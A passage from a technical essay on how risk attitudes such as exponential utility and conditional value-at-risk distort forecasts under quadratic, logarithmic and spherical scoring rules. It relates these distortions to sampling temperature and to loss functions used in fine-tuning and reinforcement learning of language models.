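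The logarithmic score loses its advantage for very confident reports. With two outcomes, its gap is narrower than the spherical gap only for reports below 0.885, and narrower than the quadratic gap only for reports below 0.904. These limits are the same for every risk coefficient a, but the beliefs that lead to those reports depend on a. At a = 1, the spherical score distorts a forecaster's report less than the logarithmic score only if her belief exceeds 0.993, and the quadratic score does so only if it exceeds 0.996. At a = 0.1, these thresholds fall to 0.912 and 0.928. A forecaster with a = 1 and a belief of 0.999 reports 0.973 under the spherical score, 0.961 under the quadratic and 0.944 under the logarithmic.

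So none of the three rules is best for every belief on Bickel's scale. On the raw scales, the quadratic rule is best because its gap is the narrowest at every report, which makes its shift the smallest at every belief other than one half and certainty. Bickel acknowledges that some rescalings would change his ranking, though he considers them artificial. His scale makes sense for a client who is choosing a rule and can set the payments freely, but the raw comparison is the relevant one if the client is going to pay the raw scores anyway.

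Karimi and Dimitrov (2018), in *On the Road to Making Science of “Art”*, compare scoring rules for forecasters whose risk preferences are unknown but bounded. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for one rule to produce smaller deviations than another for every such forecaster, including those who are risk-seeking. They study a prediction market that pays each trader the score of her report minus the score of the previous report. They show that a trader in this market who is not risk-neutral misreports unless her belief equals the current market estimate.

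The log-odds equation shows why. If the previous report was r, the trader's gap is D(q) − D(r), which for the quadratic score is 2(q − r). The safe report is therefore r instead of one half. If a = 1 and she believes 0.9, she reports 0.884 when the market is at 0.8, compared with 0.825 when it is at one half. If she believes 0.5 and the market is at 0.8, she reports 0.599. An observer who assumed that risk-averse people move their reports toward one half would wrongly infer that her belief is above 0.599.

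### Are the distortions small?

Bickel concludes that the overall impact of nonlinear utility is "quite small", but his figures support this only when the payments are small relative to the forecaster's risk tolerance. A shift of 0.2 at a risk tolerance of 1 is not small. He expects payments to be relatively small in most assessments, and he calculates the maximum stakes that would keep the shift within 0.03. He also cites Phillips and Edwards (1966) for the possibility that people lower their reports by more than is optimal.

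Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller's plot for the quadratic score covers much stronger risk aversion. On the 0-to-1 scale, their coefficients of 0.5 to 5 correspond to values of a from 1 to 10. At a = 10, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.9 reports 0.591.

Bickel himself mentions a contrary result. In *Forecasters and Probability Forecasts*, Murphy and Winkler (1971) found that a forecaster with quadratic utility and a belief of 0.9 does best under the quadratic score by reporting about 0.641, a shift of 0.259. A forecaster with exponential utility would need a risk coefficient of about 5.7 to shift her report that far. She would then accept a certain 0.12 in place of a coin toss between 0 and 1.

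That figure looks too large for an ordinary quadratic utility function, however. Utility has to keep rising up to the top score of 1, so the most sharply curved function available is the one whose marginal utility reaches zero exactly there. Marginal utility at a score s is then proportional to 1 − s, and the odds condition becomes

$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^3=\frac{p}{1-p}=9 .$$

The solution is q = 0.675, a shift of 0.225, and any quadratic function with less curvature gives a smaller shift. A shift of 0.259 requires a function that peaks at a score of about 0.94 and then declines, so the forecaster would prefer a score of 0.94 to a score of 1. Bickel gives no parameters for Murphy and Winkler's function, so it is hard to know whether they intended the decline. A shift of 0.225 is still large, but it comes from an extreme case in which the forecaster places almost no value on a slightly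 higher score near the top of the range.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much risk aversion to assume. Under the quadratic score on its raw scale, a forecaster with a = 0.1 never reports a probability more than 0.01 away from her true belief. If the client multiplies her payments by 100, she reports as someone with a = 10 would on the raw scale.

### Risk-seeking and the jump at one half

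A risk-seeking forecaster with exponential utility has u(s) = exp(cs), where c is positive. The log-odds equation still holds with a = −c, and for the quadratic score it becomes

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}-c\,(2q-1).$$

Near one half, log-odds are about four times the distance from one half, so the equation reduces to p − ½ ≈ (1 − c/2)(q − ½). The report q is therefore about 1/(1 − c/2) times as far from one half as the belief p. At c = 1 it is about twice as far. As c approaches 2, the multiple grows without limit, and a belief slightly off one half produces a report far from it.

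| Belief | Report, c = 1 | Report, c = 2 | Report, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.071 or 0.929 |
| 0.51 | 0.520 | 0.690 | 0.933 |
| 0.60 | 0.684 | 0.867 | 0.959 |
| 0.90 | 0.957 | 0.984 | 0.994 |

The right side of the equation has slope 1/(q(1−q)) − 2c, and the first term is never less than 4. When c is 2 or less, the right side therefore rises with q throughout, so each belief has exactly one solution. When c is above 2, the slope is negative around one half. A forecaster who believes one half still satisfies the equation by reporting one half, but that report is a local minimum of her expected utility.

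At c = 3, an honest report of one half guarantees her a score of 0.75, which has a utility of 9.49. A report of 0.929 gives her 0.995 if the event happens and 0.136 if it doesn't, for an expected utility of 10.65. Reporting 0.071 gives the same two scores with the outcomes reversed, so she is indifferent between the two reports. Reporting 1 is a slightly bigger gamble than she prefers, with an expected utility of 10.54.

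If her belief rises slightly above one half, she strictly prefers the higher of the two reports. Her report therefore jumps from 0.071 to 0.929 as her belief passes one half, and no belief leads her to report anything in between. A client who saw her switch from 7% to 93% might think she had received strong new evidence, even if her belief had moved only from 0.499 to 0.501.

Squared and cubed utility fall on opposite sides of this threshold, with local coefficients u″/u′ of 1.33 and 2.67 at 0.75, the score for a report of one half. Unlike forecasters with squared or cubed utility, the exponential forecaster never reports 0 or 1 unless she is certain. Squared and cubed utility have zero marginal utility at a score of zero, so losing the last bit of score barely lowers utility, whereas exponential utility has positive marginal utility there.

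The threshold of 2 applies to the quadratic score on its raw 0-to-1 scale. The threshold is 1 on the −1 to 1 scale and 0.5 on Bickel's scale, which multiplies the raw score by 4. A mildly risk-seeking forecaster with c = 0.75 and a belief of 0.51 would report 0.516 on the raw scale. On Bickel's scale she would report 0.933, the same as someone with c = 3 on the raw scale.

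## The logarithmic score under exponential utility

For the logarithmic score, the log-odds equation has an exact solution on yes/no questions, and that solution extends to any number of outcomes. It also applies to an objective from reinforcement learning. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, train models to maximize

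$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\beta R}\right],$$

where R is the *return*, the total reward from one attempt. They credit this objective to Ronald Howard and James Matheson's *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972), a paper about sequences of decisions. When β is near zero, the objective is close to the average return. As β rises it approaches the highest possible return, and as β falls toward minus infinity it approaches the lowest.

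A forecaster with utility −exp(−as) ranks gambles exactly as this objective does with β = −a. The logarithm and the factor 1/β only convert her expected utility back into units of score. The result is the guaranteed score she would accept in place of the gamble. For a fair coin toss between scores of 1 and 0, this guaranteed score is 0.62 at β = 1.

### The report is a tempered belief

Suppose outcome i pays b ln qᵢ, where b is the stake. Since exp(−ab ln qᵢ) equals qᵢ raised to the power −ab, a risk-averse forecaster maximizes her expected utility by minimizing

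$$\sum_i p_i\,q_i^{-ab}.$$

Each term is a convex function of its qᵢ, so there is only one minimum. At that minimum, moving a sliver of probability from one outcome to another leaves the sum unchanged, which requires pᵢ divided by qᵢ^(1+ab) to be the same for every outcome. Solving for qᵢ gives

$$q_i=\frac{p_i^{\,1/(1+ab)}}{\sum_j p_j^{\,1/(1+ab)}}.$$

She raises each of her probabilities to the power 1/(1+ab) and rescales the results to sum to one, which is called *tempering*. If ab = 1, the power is one half. The square roots of 0.7 and 0.3 are 0.837 and 0.548, so a forecaster who believes 0.7 reports 0.837/(0.837 + 0.548), or about 0.604. With three outcomes, beliefs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become reports of 0.473, 0.334 and 0.193.

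With a tenth of the stake, ab falls to 0.1, and a belief of 0.7 becomes a report of 0.684.

When ab = 1, an honest report and a report of one half give her the same expected utility, whatever her belief p. She minimizes the expected value of 1/qᵢ, which is p/p + (1−p)/(1−p) = 2 if she reports honestly and also 2 if she reports one half. When ab > 1, she prefers reporting one half to reporting honestly, unless p is one half.

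Under the formula, the reported odds between any two outcomes depend only on ab and her own odds between those two. If she thinks one outcome twice as likely as another, then at ab = 1 she reports it as 1.41 times as likely. This can badly distort a forecast with many unlikely outcomes. Suppose she gives one outcome a probability of 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over a hundred others. At ab = 1, she reports 0.75 for the first outcome if asked only whether it will occur, but 0.23 if asked about all 101, because taking square roots inflates each of the hundred small probabilities. A language model predicting the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) assigns probabilities to tens of thousands of outcomes, so even mild risk aversion about its log score could make its predictions much flatter.

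### Risk-seeking and collapse

When β is positive, let c be β times the stake, so the forecaster maximizes the sum of pᵢqᵢ^c. If c is below 1, each term is concave, and the same steps as before show that the optimal qᵢ is proportional to pᵢ raised to the power 1/(1−c). At c = 0.5 the power is 2, so a forecaster who believes a binary event has probability 0.7 reports 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.845.

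| | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Report, risk-averse, ab = 1 | 0.473 | 0.334 | 0.193 |
| Report, risk-seeking, c = 0.5 | 0.783 | 0.196 | 0.022 |
| Report, risk-seeking, c = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The power grows without limit as c approaches 1. At c = 0.9 it is 10, which turns a belief of 0.51 into a report of 0.599 and a belief of 0.7 into one of 0.9998. At c = 1 the forecaster maximizes the sum of pᵢqᵢ, which is the expected value of the probability she reports for the actual outcome. She therefore puts all the probability on the most likely outcome, and she does the same for any c above 1.

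A forecaster whose belief is 0.7 but who reports 1 has a 30% chance of scoring minus infinity. She accepts this risk because her utility rises exponentially with her score, so a score of minus infinity gives her zero utility, which is barely less than she gets from a very bad finite score.

Under the quadratic score, a forecaster who is not certain still reports a probability strictly between 0 and 1, even when c exceeds the threshold of 2. The contrast with the logarithmic score follows from the log-odds equation, in which risk-seeking subtracts c times the score gap from the log-odds of the report. Under the logarithmic score, the gap equals those log-odds, so the two terms cancel at every report when c = 1. The quadratic gap never exceeds 1 in size, while log-odds grow without limit near certainty, so the terms do not cancel there and the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1.

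Machine-learning researchers have studied the same formula as a loss for training classifiers. In *A Tunable Loss Function for Robust Classification*, Sypherd, Diaz and colleagues (2019) analyze a family of losses whose parameter is the tempering power. A power of 1 gives the ordinary logarithmic loss, and an infinite power, corresponding to c = 1, leads to a single guess at the most likely label. They show that the tempered belief uniquely minimizes the expected loss, extending an earlier proof by Liao and colleagues to powers below 1.

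"Calibration" in their subtitle means *classification-calibration*, which only requires the best prediction to fall on the correct side of one half. A forecast of 99% for an event with a 51% chance would pass, which is enough for someone who needs only the right label. In their image-recognition experiments, powers above 1 could make networks more robust to wrong labels, and powers below 1 could make them more sensitive to rare classes. The best power in these experiments was usually between 0.8 and 8, which in the present notation runs from risk aversion of ab = 0.25 to risk-seeking of c = 0.875.

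### An adversary who tilts the belief

A forecaster who maximizes average score, but does not fully trust her own belief, may give the same report as one with exponential utility. Suppose that after she reports, an adversary can replace her belief p with some other distribution π in order to lower her expected score. He has to compensate her by 1/a times the relative entropy between π and p, so large changes cost him more. What she can count on is then

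$$\min_{\pi}\left[\sum_i \pi_i s_i+\frac{1}{a}\sum_i \pi_i\ln\frac{\pi_i}{p_i}\right]=-\frac{1}{a}\ln\sum_i p_i\,e^{-a s_i}.$$

The right side is the exponential-utility objective. The adversary's best choice of π multiplies each pᵢ by exp(−asᵢ) and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives more weight to outcomes with low scores. This π is the forecaster's effective probability distribution, and at her best report it equals the report. Substituting the forecaster's best reply into this game gives the minimization problem that Chambers and colleagues state for exponential utility.

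With a belief of 0.7, the logarithmic score and a = b = 1, she reports 0.604, and the adversary lowers the probability to 0.604 as well. Her expected score at that probability is −0.671, and the adversary's penalty for changing the probability adds 0.021, for a total of −0.650. If she had reported 0.7, he would have lowered the probability to 0.5, and her total would have been −0.693. Under her own belief, reporting 0.604 lowers her expected score by only 0.020 compared with reporting 0.7.

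For a risk-seeking forecaster the adversary becomes an ally, who tilts the belief toward good outcomes and charges her 1/β times the relative entropy. Under the logarithmic score, the two of them choose π to maximize

$$\left(b-\frac{1}{\beta}\right)\sum_i\pi_i\ln\pi_i+\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i\pi_i\ln p_i .$$

The sum of πᵢ ln πᵢ is highest when π puts all its probability on one outcome. Concentrating π therefore raises the score term, which is b times this sum, but it also raises the ally's penalty, which includes 1/β times the same sum. When c is below 1, the penalty grows faster, so the optimal π stops short of certainty. At c = 1, the two terms cancel, leaving only the second sum, which is highest when π puts all its probability on the most likely outcome.

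Nau, Jose and Winkler (2007), in *Scoring Rules, Entropy, and Imprecise Probabilities*, describe a duality of this kind for betting. A risk-averse bettor with belief p faces a risk-neutral opponent who holds a set of probability distributions. If the bettor has exponential utility, finding her best bets is equivalent to finding the π in the opponent's set that minimizes the same relative entropy.

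### The power and pseudospherical families

We can also interpret the logarithmic score in terms of bets. Suppose the forecaster divides a dollar among the outcomes, placing qᵢ on outcome i, and every outcome pays at the same odds. Her winnings are proportional to qᵢ, so her logarithmic score is the logarithm of her winnings plus a constant. Exponential utility over the score is therefore power utility over money. At c = 0.5 she has square-root utility for money, which makes her risk-averse about money even though she is risk-seeking about her score. At c = 1 she is risk-neutral about money and bets the whole dollar on the outcome she considers most likely.

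Nau and colleagues show that the utility such a bettor ends up with is itself a scoring rule. With t for the tempering power 1/(1−c), her utility when outcome i occurs is

$$q_i^{\,c}=\frac{p_i^{\,t-1}}{\left(\sum_j p_j^{\,t}\right)^{(t-1)/t}} .$$

This is the *pseudospherical score* of her belief, which I. J. Good proposed in 1971 as a generalization of the spherical score. The two scores are the same at t = 2. A forecaster with c = 0.5 who believes 0.7 reports 0.845 and, if the event happens, gets a utility of √0.845 = 0.919. A risk-neutral forecaster scored with the spherical score gets the same utility for honestly reporting 0.7. Orders t below 1 correspond to risk aversion, once the formula includes a factor of 1/(t−1) to keep the sign right, and the order approaches 1 as the forecaster becomes risk-neutral.

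The *power family* generalizes the quadratic score in a similar way. It arises when the bettor pays for her bets out of separate funds that she values linearly. For an honest forecaster with a given belief, the two families' scores differ only by a positive factor and a constant. But the factor and constant depend on the belief, so the families penalize dishonesty differently.

Nau and colleagues also argue for measuring forecasts against a baseline, such as historical weather records or market odds, instead of against the uniform distribution. If the baseline probabilities are mᵢ and the score is ln(qᵢ/mᵢ), the best report is proportional to

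$$p_i^{\,t}\,m_i^{\,1-t}.$$

A risk-averse forecaster then shifts her report from her belief toward the baseline, as a trader in a prediction market shifts hers toward the current estimate. At ab = 1, the log-odds of her report are halfway between those of her belief and the baseline, so a belief of 0.7 and a baseline of 0.9 give a report of 0.82.

### Sampling temperature

Language models have a *temperature* setting, T. Before sampling the next token, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and renormalizes. A risk-averse report follows the same formula with T = 1 + ab, but temperature usually acts on a different distribution.

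Suppose a model writes its forecasts as text, with a 60% chance of writing "70%" and a 40% chance of writing "80%". If each number is a single token, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes those chances to 55% and 45%. Neither forecast moves toward 50%, and the average forecast rises slightly, from 74% to 74.5%. Risk aversion at ab = 1 would instead lower a 70% forecast to 60.4%.

A risk-averse training objective and a higher temperature distort the forecast in the same way if the client reads it from the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens "yes" and "no". Raising the temperature to 2 then changes 0.7 to 0.604, and a client who sees 0.604 could not tell whether the training objective or the temperature produced it.

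### Probability floors

A floor can limit either the report or the score. If the client requires every reported probability to be at least 0.001, the forecaster assigns 0.001 to any outcome whose tempered probability would be lower, and tempers the rest by the same power as before. On a yes/no question, the floor changes a risk-neutral forecaster's report only for beliefs below 0.001. At ab = 1 it changes her report only for beliefs below about one in a million, because tempering already raises small probabilities, but at c = 0.5 it does so for every belief below 0.031. When c is 1 or more, the floor keeps her report from collapsing to certainty, so she reports 0.999 for any belief above one half.

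If the floor applies to the score instead, a forecaster with c of 1 or more reports 1 and risks a score of −6.9. A forecaster with ab = 1 would benefit from reporting 0 only for events she thinks have a probability below about four in a million.

### Later rewards in the same exponential

If an attempt earns some other reward L besides the forecasting score, an objective that averages returns treats the two separately. The exponential multiplies them together. Let wᵢ be the expected value of exp(−aL) given outcome i. If L does not depend on the report, the best report is proportional to

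$$(p_i\,w_i)^{1/(1+ab)} .$$

If L is also independent of the outcome, wᵢ is the same for every i and drops out, so adding scores from unrelated questions doesn't change the forecaster's report. If the later reward depends on the outcome, she uses her report as insurance, as the umbrella seller does.

For example, suppose a model assigns probability 0.7 to its chosen answer being right. It receives 1 if the answer is right, plus the logarithmic score of its stated confidence. At a = b = 1, its best report is 0.481, which implies that the answer is more likely wrong than right. The reward that Damani and colleagues used, correctness plus a quadratic score, would have the same problem under this objective, with a best report of about 0.475. They maximized the average reward instead, and the correctness term does not affect the best confidence in that case.

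Tempering a whole text is different from tempering each of its tokens, because later forecasts affect earlier ones. Suppose a text begins with A or B with equal probability. After A the next token is certain, and after B there are two equally likely continuations. A model that is risk-seeking about each token separately, with c = 0.5, gives A its true probability of one half. If the exponential applies to the total log score of the text, the model gives A two thirds, because the token after A is easier to predict than the token after B.

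### Language models trained on exponential objectives

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to predict each successive token of example texts, normally with the logarithmic loss. The next token is the outcome and the model's probability for it is the report. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, replaced this loss with

$$\frac{1-q^{c}}{c},$$

where q is the probability given to the actual token. Minimizing it is the same as maximizing the risk-seeking exponential utility of that token's log score, at a stake of one. They motivate the loss differently, as a way of trusting what the model learned in pretraining, and they trained with c = 1 and c = 10, at the collapse threshold and far beyond it.

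The c = 1 loss raised average accuracy on mathematics from 22.7% to 36.5% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 17.0% to 32.8% for a 1.5-billion-parameter one. It made almost no difference on medical questions. The logarithmic loss did better on puzzles unlike anything in the pretraining data.

These gains may come from giving improbable tokens less weight in training, rather than from the collapse itself. A training step raises the correct token's probability q with a strength proportional to q^c(1−q). At q = 0.01, this factor is 0.99 under the logarithmic loss but 0.0099 at c = 1, so improbable tokens have little effect on training there. When Li and colleagues kept the logarithmic loss but skipped every token with a probability below 0.2, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 38.2%, slightly better than with c = 1.

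Li and colleagues mainly compare accuracy, which can improve while the probabilities become far too confident. They describe pretrained models as reasonably well calibrated, but a model that fully optimized the c = 1 loss would lose that calibration. Even so, *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), a study of training models on long chains of reasoning, describes the loss as one of two widely used for fine-tuning.

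Jiang and colleagues use exponential utility in reinforcement learning to stop models from settling on the few solutions they already favor. They reward correct answers to mathematics problems with 1 and wrong ones with 0. At β = 2, a correct answer to a problem the model solves 10% of the time counts about 37 times as much as one to a problem it solves 90% of the time. The ratio is 9 when training maximizes the average reward (without dividing by the spread of rewards). With one of their training sets, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a single attempt was 28.6%, compared with 26.6% under standard GRPO, and its chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts was 48.3%, compared with 45.3%.

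They also measured the variety of answers and the entropy of the model's outputs, but not calibration, and its responses included no probability estimates to score. *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026) adapts the method to diffusion language models, which reveal a text over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. It lets the risk adjustment depend on how much text the model has revealed.

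Training a forecaster with Jiang and colleagues' objective would not produce the tempered report. The objective applies the exponential to rewards from the model's own attempts at one prompt, and averages over prompts only after taking the logarithm. A resolved question has one outcome, so a model that always states the same probability for it gets the same score on every attempt. With no variation in score for the objective to reward or penalize, the honest report is the best of these constant reports.

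However, the model can do better by varying its reports between attempts. Suppose a group of questions look alike to the model, 70% of them resolve yes, and the reward is the logarithmic score with β = 2. Always reporting 0.7 earns −0.611 per question. With enough attempts at each question, reporting 1 on 70% of them and 0 on the other 30% earns −0.305, because some attempts at every question are exactly right and the exponential gives those most of the weight. This policy is the best one for any β above 1, so the model expresses certainty on every attempt even though its reports average 0.7.

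## Conditional value-at-risk objectives

*Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) at level α, a number between 0 and 1, is the average of the worst fraction α of scores. It gives the better scores no weight, whereas exponential utility gives every possible score some weight. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α falls toward 0 it approaches the lowest possible score.

Under the quadratic score, an honest report of 0.9 scores 0.99 if it rains and 0.19 if it stays dry. At α = 0.5, the worst half of the forecaster's outcomes, by probability, consists of the 0.1 probability that it stays dry and 0.4 of the 0.9 probability that it rains. Her CVaR is therefore (0.1 × 0.19 + 0.4 × 0.99)/0.5, or 0.83, compared with an average score of 0.91.

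Splitting the rainy outcome this way changes the result. Papers on language models often define CVaR as the average of all rewards at or below the α-quantile, which gives the same number when rewards vary continuously. But a forecaster facing one yes/no question has only two possible scores. Her median score is 0.99 and both scores are at or below it, so that definition gives the ordinary average of 0.91. The results below use the version that splits ties.

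### Two ways to write CVaR

Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, developed a method for choosing investment portfolios that finds the boundary of the tail and optimizes CVaR at the same time. For rewards, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, write the formula as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(S)=\max_{\eta}\left\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta-S)_+\big]\right\}.$$

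Here S is the score, η is a threshold, and (η−S)₊ is the score's shortfall below the threshold, or zero if there is none. The best threshold is the α-quantile. In the example, this threshold is 0.99 and the average shortfall is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the formula gives 0.99 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.83, as before.

The other form brings back the adversary of the previous section, who could change the forecaster's belief after she reported but had to compensate her for large changes. Under CVaR his changes cost him nothing, but he may not multiply the probability of any outcome by more than 1/α:

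$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(S)=\min_{\pi}\sum_i\pi_i s_i,\qquad 0\le\pi_i\le\frac{p_i}{\alpha},\quad \sum_i\pi_i=1 .$$

The forecaster raises the probability of the worst outcome to its limit, then that of the next worst, until he has assigned a total probability of 1. This is the same as averaging the worst fraction α of scores. If α = 0.5 and he believes the chance of rain is 0.9, he can give a dry day any probability from 0 to 0.2, and he picks 0.2.

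### One yes/no question

Suppose the belief p is at least one half, the rule is symmetric and strictly proper, and the forecaster considers a report above one half. She then scores lower if the event doesn't happen, so the adversary multiplies the probability of that outcome, 1−p, by 1/α. If (1−p)/α is below one half, her best report is the altered belief, 1 − (1−p)/α.

If it is above one half, the altered belief favors the other side, and every step from one half toward certainty lowers her CVaR. Crossing to a report below one half doesn't help either, because the adversary then raises the probability of the event instead. She therefore reports exactly one half, where both outcomes pay the same and he has nothing to exploit. Putting the two cases together,

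$$q=\max\left\{\tfrac12,\;1-\frac{1-p}{\alpha}\right\}.$$

| Belief | Report, α = 0.5 | Report, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The results for beliefs below one half are symmetric. The forecaster reports one half for every belief from α/2 to 1 − α/2, which is 0.05 to 0.95 when α = 0.1. A client who sees only the report cannot distinguish between these beliefs. Outside this range, she multiplies the probability of the less likely outcome by 1/α. Her report differs most from her belief at the edges of the range, where the difference is (1−α)/2.

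A forecaster with smooth utility has no such zone. She treats a small enough gamble almost as a risk-neutral person would, so if her belief differs from one half, she moves her report at least slightly toward her belief. CVaR penalizes even tiny gambles. At a belief of 0.7, raising the report from 0.50 to 0.51 under the quadratic score gains 0.0099 if it rains and loses 0.0101 if it doesn't. The average gain is 0.0039. But dry weather has a weight of 0.6 in the worst half of outcomes, so the same step lowers the average score there by 0.0021.

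The derivation holds for any symmetric, strictly proper rule. It requires only that the less likely outcome gives a lower score when the report is above one half, and that an honest report is best for the altered belief. The quadratic, logarithmic and spherical scores therefore lead to identical reports under CVaR, whereas the reports can differ substantially under exponential utility. The stake b does not affect the report either, because multiplying every score by b multiplies CVaR by b.

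An analyst can prefer reporting one half to reporting honestly even when one half is not her best report. In an example from Liu and Saona's *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), an analyst thinks a project has a 75% chance of succeeding, and an investor pays her 100 times the quadratic score. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25, while a report of one half pays 75 either way. Liu and Saona point out that a sufficiently risk-averse analyst would prefer the 75. An analyst who maximizes CVaR prefers one half to honesty whenever α is below two thirds, but one half is her best report only when α is one half or less. At α = 0.6, for example, reporting 0.583 is better.

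### Rules that are not symmetric

The flat zone forms at the report for which the rule pays the same under both outcomes. In a prediction market that pays each trader her score minus the previous trader's, this is the previous report. If the previous report was 0.8 and α = 0.5, a trader with any belief from 0.4 to 0.9 repeats 0.8 and is certain to earn nothing. An observer would see no trade and might conclude that she agreed with the market.

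Adding a reward for correctness moves the safe point to zero. Under the reward that Damani and colleagues used, correctness plus a quadratic term, a wrong answer earns less than a right one at every confidence above zero. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, the report that maximizes CVaR is 1 − (1−p)/α or zero, whichever is larger. At α = 0.5, this report is 0.4 for an answer that is 70% likely to be right and zero for one that is 50% likely to be right.

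This also weakens the incentive to answer correctly. With the best report, the CVaR is the square of the stated confidence, and both are zero for every answer whose chance of being right is 1−α or less. At α = 0.5, the model is therefore indifferent between an answer that is 40% likely to be right and one that is certainly wrong.

Replacing the quadratic term with the logarithmic score reverses the incentive. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way on a toy prediction task, it almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence. Its calibration was almost perfect, but its accuracy was zero, compared with 34.4% for a model trained with the quadratic term.

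### Many outcomes

With more than two outcomes, the adversary's limits still determine the report. Under a symmetric rule, shifting probability from a more likely outcome to a less likely one, without overshooting, lowers the expected score of an honest forecaster. The adversary keeps making such shifts until the smaller entries reach their limits and the larger ones are level. The report is

$$q_i=\min\left\{\frac{p_i}{\alpha},\;\kappa\right\},$$

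where κ is a common cap that makes the entries sum to one. For beliefs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and α = 0.5, the limits are 1.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A cap of 0.4 gives a report of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

| α | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| 0.3 or less | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

At α = 0.5, the forecaster thinks the first outcome is 3.5 times as likely as the second but reports them as equally likely. A risk-averse forecaster with strictly concave utility shrinks such a ratio but keeps it above 1, so a client can still recover her ranking. Under CVaR, the most likely outcomes can receive equal reported probabilities, which hides their ranking. Reported probabilities below the cap keep their exact ratios to one another, as those of the second and third outcomes do at α = 0.8.

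CVaR also inflates the total probability of a long list of unlikely outcomes less than tempering does. In the earlier example, with 0.9 on one outcome and the rest spread over a hundred others, a forecaster at α = 0.5 doubles each of the small probabilities. She therefore reports 0.8 for the first outcome, compared with 0.23 under tempering at ab = 1. She also reports 0.8 if the client asks only whether the first outcome will occur.

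Under CVaR, however, the two ways of asking can produce different reports. For the beliefs in the table at α = 0.5, she reports 0.4 for the first outcome when asked about all three and 0.5 when asked about it alone.

### Worst cases and maximum entropy

The reports in the table approach the uniform distribution as α falls and reach it at α = 0.3. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, explain why worst-case reasoning leads there. They consider a forecaster who knows only that the true distribution belongs to some convex set and wants the report with the highest guaranteed expected score. Under broad regularity conditions, her best report is the distribution in the set with the most entropy.

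Entropy here means an honest forecaster's expected loss, so it depends on the scoring rule. It equals −G in the notation of the first section. For the logarithmic score, it is the *Shannon entropy*, −Σᵢ πᵢ ln πᵢ. For the quadratic score on a yes/no question, it is π(1−π), apart from a constant.

For a yes/no event, the tangent formula from the first section proves the result in a few steps. Let q be the probability at which G is lowest within the allowed interval. If the true probability is π, reporting q earns an expected score of

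$$G(q)+(\pi-q)\,G'(q).$$

Since G is lowest at q, it cannot fall as we start to move from q toward any other allowed π, so the second term is never negative. Reporting q therefore guarantees at least G(q). Any other report earns less than G(q) when the true probability is q, so it guarantees less. The same argument works for many outcomes, with a gradient in place of the slope.

The forecaster in this argument may report any distribution, even one outside the set. Grünwald and Dawid stress that the best report falls inside the set, and that they derive this rather than assume it. They trace the result for the logarithmic score to Topsøe (1979) and extend it to general losses. They decline to recommend either worst-case reasoning or entropy maximization, and note that maximizing entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating.

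For a CVaR forecaster, the set contains every distribution that multiplies no outcome's probability by more than 1/α, so a smaller α makes the set larger. With n outcomes, the set includes the uniform distribution when α is at most n times the smallest probability in her belief. For the beliefs in the table, this threshold is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. Under a symmetric rule, the uniform distribution has the most entropy, so she reports it whenever α is at or below the threshold. The uniform distribution is also the *minimax* forecast, the one whose worst possible score is highest. A forecaster with exponential utility approaches it as her risk aversion grows, but never reaches it unless her belief is already uniform.

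A client can change which probability in the set the forecaster reports by changing the scoring rule. *Proper scoring rules for general decision models* (Chambers, 2008) shows that a worst-case forecaster always reports a probability from her set, and that for every probability in the set, some proper scoring rule leads her to report it. With a belief of 0.7 and α = 0.5, the set runs from 0.4 to 1. Under a rule whose safe report was 0.7, she would report her belief, but the client would have to know that belief to design the rule, and she would also report 0.7 if she believed 0.5.

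### One tail over many different questions

A training batch may contain hundreds of questions with different probabilities, and the trainer may pool their individual scores and take the worst fraction α of the pool. This objective differs from one based on the tail of the total score. Whether a question's score falls in the pooled tail depends on the scores of the other questions, so the objective distorts different beliefs.

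We label each question so that the model's belief p is at least one half, and we assume that its beliefs match the true frequencies. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula has one threshold η for the whole pool of questions. With η fixed, maximizing the formula means maximizing the average of min(S, η), where S is the score on a question. The model should therefore answer each question as if its utility rose one for one with the score up to η and was flat above it.

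Let c be the report that scores exactly η when the more likely outcome occurs. If the report is no higher than c, both possible scores are at or below the threshold, so the objective is the ordinary expected score and moving closer to p improves it. Raising the report above c gains nothing if the likelier outcome occurs and loses score if it doesn't. The best report is therefore

$$q=\min\{p,\,c\}.$$

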